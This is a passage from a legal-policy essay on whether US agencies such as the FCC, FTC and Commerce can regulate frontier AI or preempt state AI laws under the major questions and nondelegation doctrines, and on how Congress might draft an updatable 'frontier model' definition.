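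FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has pointed to section 253, which bars state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, and section 332, which deals with mobile services. In Communications Daily's *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI* (2025), Levin, an analyst at the research firm New Street, replies that he knows of no state AI law that does what either section covers. Carr's reading could work in a narrow case. Section 253 would expressly empower the FCC to step in if a state restricted AI tools so severely that a telephone company could not run its network, but a law requiring a developer to publish a safety plan does not have that effect.

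A court would probably reject a general AI disclosure standard without needing the doctrine, since the FCC's reading of the statute is not the best one and *Loper Bright* ended deference. Even if the FCC found a plausible reading, the doctrine would make it hard to defend, because the agency would be claiming a new power under an old statute and has no record of judging AI safety. The Senate also voted 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which is a much more specific refusal than the usual stalled bills. In the eviction case, the Supreme Court said that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to shift power significantly from the states to the federal government. The dispute would also be domestic, and six justices accept the doctrine in domestic cases.

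The FCC has done little beyond asking questions. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks and included questions about state AI laws. California's attorney general joined 23 others in opposing preemption, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Industry groups supported the inquiry, as Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reports. The day after Trump signed his order, Carr said the FCC would open the proceeding on a disclosure standard, Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. The order's 90-day deadline for opening it starts only when Commerce publishes its list of state laws. The FCC does not appear to have adopted any standard by the end of November 2026.

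The Communications Act also contains an emergency power, section 606(c), which LawAI treats as a more remote possibility. It allows the President, in a war or national emergency, to close or take over devices that emit certain electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. Most computers and data centers arguably fit that description. But LawAI says no President has ever used the section, and using it to shut down AI training would be close to a textbook case of claiming a broad power from an obscure provision.

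### The FTC's general words

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An AI company that lies to customers about its product plainly breaks this law, but it is much less clear that the FTC could use it to set safety standards for frontier models.

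Congress has authorized the FTC to write rules defining specific unfair or deceptive practices, using a slow procedure that Congress added in 1975. A rule against misreporting safety tests to customers would fit easily within that authority. A rule forbidding anyone to release a frontier model without an outside audit would have to treat every unaudited release as "unfair", and courts would have most of the usual reasons to consider it a major question. The FTC's lack of experience would also count against the audit rule. LawAI cites commentators who consider section 5 of the FTC Act an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development, which the agency has not traditionally handled.

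The FTC could try to reach the same result one company at a time. LawAI's model is the agency's data security campaign, in which the FTC sued companies on the theory that failing to protect customers' data was unfair. Most of the companies settled and agreed to better security and outside audits, so judges seldom had to decide how broadly "unfair" applies. In several cases, companies also had to delete AI models built with illegally collected data. LawAI suggests that similar cases against AI labs could produce something close to a licensing system, though it regards this as a stopgap.

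### Whether the doctrine covers enforcement

Regulating AI through enforcement cases would be much more attractive if the major questions doctrine applied only to rules. Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann argued for that limit in a 2024 article. A rule binds the public, whereas an agency that brings a case asks a judge to apply existing law to one defendant. They also think enforcement is less "major" by nature because it proceeds case by case.

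Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, disagrees. He mainly argues that an agency can announce a new reading of an old statute, threaten to sue, and change an industry's behavior without writing a rule. A company that loses may also be held liable for conduct that seemed legal at the time. His leading example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which sued cryptocurrency companies under securities laws from the 1930s while Congress was still debating how to regulate them. He adds that if the doctrine did not apply to enforcement, agencies would have a reason to avoid rulemaking, which at least gives the public notice and a chance to comment.

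He also has a good answer to the point about size. In *West Virginia*, the Court considered everything the EPA could do under its reading of the statute, including closing every coal plant, not only the plan under review. A judge could likewise ask what the FTC could do to the whole AI industry if its theory against one company were right.

Capozzi's precedents are more mixed. In an 1897 case that began as an enforcement action, the Supreme Court ruled that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set railroad rates and demanded "clear and direct" language, a standard close to the modern test. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Court read the State Department's power to refuse passports narrowly, but to protect the freedom to travel, which is a different concern. *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) is more useful. The Attorney General had issued an interpretation of drug law that would have stopped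 doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide, and the Court doubted that Congress had settled so large a debate in "oblique" language.

In 2023, a federal appeals court applied the doctrine against a National Labor Relations Board decision about union T-shirts at Tesla. The same year, in *SEC v. Terraform Labs*, a trial judge refused to apply it to cryptocurrency because he did not think the industry was important enough. That reasoning would not help the FTC much in a case about AI, which a court is more likely to consider important enough.

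Capozzi is probably right that the doctrine can apply to enforcement, since a court has to decide what the statute means whether the agency issues a rule or brings a case. Most FTC cases would still be unaffected. A suit over a false claim about a chatbot uses a power the agency has long had. The doctrine would matter if the FTC sued a lab for releasing a model without safety practices that no law requires, and the lab fought the case instead of settling.

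Demands for information are even less vulnerable to a major questions challenge. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency study an industry and make companies answer questions without accusing them of anything. It expressly covers "annual or special" reports, so the objection to recurring reports that critics raised against the Defense Production Act rule does not apply. The FTC also uses subpoenas to investigate possible violations. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Courts normally enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the documents are reasonably relevant. Either company would have a better chance of succeeding with a major questions argument if the FTC later sued it on a new theory of what counts as unfair.

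### The FTC's argument against state AI laws

Trump's order gave the FTC 90 days to issue its statement on state laws, but the agency did not propose one until July 1, 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning that users expect an AI system to pursue accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward another goal, such as an ideological one. Ordinary errors would not count as deception. A company could not excuse the deception by saying that state law required it, and a state law that did require it would be invalid to that extent.

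The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The FTC (2026) said when announcing the proposal that the law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law and had not shown how obeying such laws deceives anyone.

The proposal contains a strong argument against preemption. Under the proposal, a company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what its model aims to do, so it could usually comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC Act by adjusting its outputs and disclosing that it does so. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC might still call the state law an "obstacle" to the federal one, because some adjustments are hard to disclose fully. That is a weaker claim than saying a company cannot comply with both.

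The doctrine's role here is less direct than in the FCC's case. If a state forced companies to deceive customers, the Constitution would make federal law prevail, and the FTC would need no special power to preempt. The dispute is over whether "deceptive" covers an undisclosed effort to avoid discrimination. Bullock says the preemption theory was new, as far as he knew. He also recalls that President Biden's FTC treated the sale of racially biased algorithms as a possible violation of the same statute. Two administrations have thus drawn nearly opposite duties from the same general words, and a judge might well doubt that Congress had clearly chosen either.

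No one has tested this theory in court. A policy statement generally cannot preempt a state law on its own, so a ruling would have to come from a case in which the FTC or a company relied on the theory. If Capozzi is right about enforcement, a state could then raise the major questions doctrine in response. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026 with a narrower one based on consumer notices, before any court ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the original. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the FTC's statement as a proposal.

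## What Congress can write, and what agencies can do without it

Congress could remove most of these doubts with a new law, but it would have to specify which AI models the law covers. That is difficult because this year's most advanced models will be ordinary in a few years. Bullock and colleagues at LawAI examine the problem in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

### A definition that has to keep up

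Congress can put the whole definition in the statute, usually as an amount of computing power used in training. Developers can estimate that amount before training, so they know whether the law will apply to them. But the number goes out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed the limit, and officials had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

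Congress can instead let an agency update the definition. Under a narrow grant, the agency can change a numerical threshold but not the kind of test. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took this form. It would have let a state agency set new computing thresholds from 2027, but it would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could have changed that figure.

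Under a broad grant of authority, the agency can use whatever test works best. But a company may argue that Congress never clearly authorized the test the agency chose, or that Congress unconstitutionally gave away its own power.

### Why the power to define should be express

A lawsuit over electric motors shows what can go wrong when Congress does not say who may define a term. A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule under Chevron deference.

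Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself which motors are small. The department could still argue that its power to set standards for small motors implies a power to define them, but Bullock and colleagues think this argument is probably less likely to succeed than the old one.

*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) explains that Congress could have avoided the dispute over "small electric motor" by expressly giving the department discretion to define the term. The court would then ask only whether the rule fell within that discretion, not whether it reflected the best reading of the statute. A law that expressly let the Commerce Department define "frontier model" would have the same effect. Bullock also suggests that Congress could tell courts to accept an agency's reasonable readings of particular provisions in an AI law, which would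 restore Chevron deference for those provisions.

### A licensing law, ten years later

Even an express power to define a term may not satisfy the major questions doctrine. Bullock and colleagues imagine a federal law that requires licenses for frontier models and lets BIS define and regularly update the "technical conditions" that make a model count as one. BIS starts with a threshold for training compute. Ten years later, developers invent a new kind of AI system that reaches cutting-edge capabilities with relatively little compute, so BIS adds a capability test that requires licenses for some models because of what they can do.

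A company that now needs a license could argue that performance on a capability test is not a "technical condition", because assessing it takes far more judgment than counting operations. It could also argue that the question is major, because BIS is extending licensing to a new and valuable part of the industry, and that ten years of relying on compute show how BIS understood its power. General words about technical conditions, it could add, do not clearly authorize such a large expansion. Bullock and colleagues think a court "with deregulatory inclinations" might agree.

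BIS would have a better case than most of the agencies that have lost. Congress would have created the licensing scheme itself and told BIS to keep the definition current, so nobody could accuse BIS of finding a licensing power in an obscure provision. But *West Virginia* would still help the company, because the EPA also had express power to choose a "system" and lost when it chose one very different from the usual kind. Roberts accepted that "system" could describe the EPA's plan but found the grant too vague to authorize it.

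The government would probably win anyway. A capability test would still pick out individual models for the same license, whereas the EPA's plan would have changed how the whole country generated electricity. Congress could avoid most of this argument, though, by writing the law more carefully. In plain words, it could include clauses like these:

- "The Secretary may define 'frontier model' by rule, and must review the definition every year and update it as AI changes." This answers the *Loper Bright* objection that Congress never gave the agency power to define the term.
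- "The definition may use computing power, tested capabilities or any other measure of danger. The Secretary may replace one measure with another, even if the new definition covers models or companies that the old one did not." This answers the company's main objection in the BIS example, because Congress would have expressly approved both the change of test and the expansion.
- "The definition must cover only models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths or a major cyberattack, or that could escape human control. The Secretary must consider test results, advances in efficiency and the cost to developers." By stating a purpose and naming the factors, this answers the nondelegation objection that the agency has no guidance.
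- "No one may release a frontier model without a license. The Secretary must grant the license if the developer has tested the model for these dangers and reduced them to the level set in this Act." This answers the most basic major questions objection, because Congress itself would have decided that developers need licenses. The Act would also have to set that level, or at least say how the agency should set it.

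These clauses let the agency choose freely among measurements but limit the dangers it can regulate. That seems the best available compromise between a definition that goes out of date and one that a court might reject.

Updating the definition would still take time, because an agency must normally publish a proposed change, consider public comments and wait at least 30 days after issuing the final rule. This process can take months to years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Congress could shorten these steps for frontier models or set a deadline for finishing them.

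### How much Congress can delegate

The nondelegation doctrine limits how broad the grant can be, but so far it has allowed very broad ones. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave the agency an intelligible principle to follow. It has accepted instructions as general as regulating in the "public interest", and has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no criterion for doing so. The other let him approve codes of conduct for industries throughout the country, with almost no standards to guide his decisions.

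Congress must give an agency more guidance when it delegates more power. It has to give hardly any for the agency to define a minor technical term, but it must give "substantial guidance" for the agency to make rules for the whole economy. Congress would therefore need to give less guidance on how to define "frontier model" if the definition only triggered a reporting requirement than if it decided who needed a license.

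When Bullock and colleagues wrote, there was some prospect that the Supreme Court would adopt a stricter nondelegation test. According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), four justices had signaled support in *Gundy* for reviving the nondelegation doctrine. Gorsuch argued in his *Gundy* dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only "filling up the details". Under that test, choosing between compute and capabilities might count as a policy decision.

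The Supreme Court disappointed those hopes in June 2025, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, low-income customers, schools and libraries. The statute describes this "universal service" as an "evolving level" of services that the FCC must set periodically as technology advances. The challengers argued that this let the FCC redefine the program however it liked.

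The Court disagreed, 6–3. Kagan wrote for the majority that requiring the program to evolve was a direction from Congress, and an almost inevitable one given technological change. If Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could update the services, but it could still pay only for those that were essential, widely used and affordable.

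This ruling makes a nondelegation challenge to a flexible definition of "frontier model" much less threatening. A law that required BIS to update the definition as AI changed, but only to address stated dangers, would look a lot like the statute the Court upheld. It would still need more detailed guidance if it created an economy-wide licensing scheme. As the Cato Institute points out, no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a statute in a future case, but only Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent, so he would need two more votes.

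The majority also upheld the statute partly by reading its limits strictly. The challengers had treated the FCC's criteria as suggestions, but the Court held that they were mandatory. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that Kagan cited *Loper Bright* in adopting this narrower reading of the FCC's powers. A court could uphold an AI law in the same way, which would leave the agency with less flexibility.

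The ruling does not reduce the major questions risk that Bullock and colleagues describe. Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the end of Chevron deference and the major questions doctrine had already eased many concerns about broad delegations. In his view, courts can tolerate a broad statute partly because they will demand clear authorization when an agency uses it for something major. Courts are therefore more likely to strike down a particular rule from an AI agency than the agency's whole statute.

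Kavanaugh also thinks that giving such powers to an independent agency, whose leaders the President cannot fire at will, raises a serious constitutional problem. Congress could avoid that dispute by putting an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department.

### Who should make the choice

Like Lazarus, Kagan objects that Congress often writes broad laws on purpose. "Congress knows what it doesn't and can't know when it drafts a statute," she wrote in her *West Virginia* dissent. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, she said courts would now play a commanding role on AI. Kavanaugh replies in *Consumers' Research* that courts presume Congress intends to make major policy decisions itself.

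Kavanaugh's argument is convincing on whether AI developers should need licenses. Congress can make that political choice about costs and risks without predicting the technology, and voters can hold it responsible. But nobody in Congress can know now which measurement will best identify a dangerous model in ten years, so Kagan has the better argument on the choice of measurement. If Congress had chosen licensing and a court then rejected BIS's capability test, the court would be using the doctrine where the case for it is weakest.

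Clear laws are also harder to pass. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by former FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler and another former FCC official, says that ambiguity was essential to winning enough votes for the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It concludes that passing an AI law that expressly addresses every possible major question may be nearly impossible. But a law may not need to address every such question. The universal service provision that the Court upheld in 2025 comes from the 1996 act, and it survived because Congress had stated its purposes and limits.

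### Bills pending in late 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have express power to set minimum requirements for large developers' safety plans and to license the independent organizations that assess the largest developers. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

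The bill would resolve most major questions objections to these powers because it grants them explicitly. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

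The bill's definition of "frontier model" is much less flexible. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may only raise that threshold. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold. In the BIS example, the Under Secretary could not cover the new low-compute system at all, so a court would never reach the major questions doctrine. The definition gives developers more certainty, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a system.

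European law is more flexible. The Center for Data Innovation, which argues that definitions should evolve, notes that the European Commission can amend the thresholds in the EU's AI Act as algorithms and hardware improve.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. Congress could set a spending threshold in the statute to identify those companies, which would probably remain useful longer than a computing threshold. However, a spending threshold would miss a small company that made a dangerous breakthrough cheaply. The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending to decide which developers have heavier duties, but a developer must first have trained, or started training, a model above the computing threshold.

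Senate negotiators were discussing a different bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. An express power to block models would be strong protection against a major questions challenge. But if the final text did not define "unsafe", companies would have good reason to sue over its meaning. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

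### Smaller rules and indirect methods

Agencies can also try to avoid raising a major question. In *Major Questions Avoidance and Anti-Avoidance*, Hemel (2025) describes four ways to do this, which he calls slicing, lumping, glossing and bypassing.

Slicing means dividing a large rule into smaller ones under the same statute. BIS could, for example, write one reporting rule for models with hacking capabilities and another for models with biological capabilities. Each rule would be safer from legal challenge, but it would cover fewer companies and need its own paperwork, which takes time. Courts may also recognize the tactic and strike down the smaller rules anyway. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued its eviction moratorium in stages of one to four months, and the Supreme Court struck down the fifth stage.

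In lumping, an agency combines rules under different statutes to reach a common goal. After the Supreme Court blocked President Biden's student-loan plan, his administration turned to other laws, and by May 2024 it reported canceling $167 billion of debt without using the statute at issue in that case. An appeals court blocked some later measures. For AI, the government could combine Defense Production Act reports, checks on foreign cloud customers and FTC cases about false safety claims. The combination could give officials a lot of information about frontier models, but it would not amount to a general license, because none of those laws clearly authorizes one.

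Glossing means describing a rule in dry technical language so that it seems less important. This leaves the rule's reach unchanged, but it gives little protection if a judge looks at everything the agency could do under its reading of the statute. Politicians also dislike glossing because they want credit for large achievements.

Agencies can bypass rulemaking by bringing enforcement cases or issuing guidance documents. Enforcement binds one company at a time. Guidance can address a whole industry but is not supposed to create new duties, so a company can ignore it unless the statute already requires the same thing. Guidance can still be challenged in court. Federal courts in Texas, for example, allowed a challenge to the Department of Health and Human Services' 2022 guidance on emergency abortions after finding that it had concrete legal consequences.

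Wheeler and his co-author at Brookings prefer to use the government's buying power, with federal, state and local governments buying AI services only from companies that kept their safety commitments to the White House. They think the Supreme Court would find it difficult to interfere with this. They are probably too confident, since in 2022 two federal appeals courts applied the major questions doctrine against President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors. A condition on the AI product the government buys would be easier to defend than one on a contractor's whole business. But procurement rules don't bind a developer willing to give up government sales, and the usual penalty for breaking them is a lost contract.

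### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give the government and "trusted partners" early access to frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Officials must develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly disclaims a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

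Officials can therefore use a capability test, and presumably change it as needed, without the legal risk that BIS would face under a licensing law, because a company with no duty to take part has little to challenge in court. But the government gives up the power to require access or delay a release. The testing also covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or the loss of human control.

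Participation may be less voluntary in practice. A commentary on Mondaq warns that developers who refuse could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* adds that the federal government is a significant customer for many developers. Officials would need legal authority beyond the order to punish a company for refusing, and the company could sue, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.
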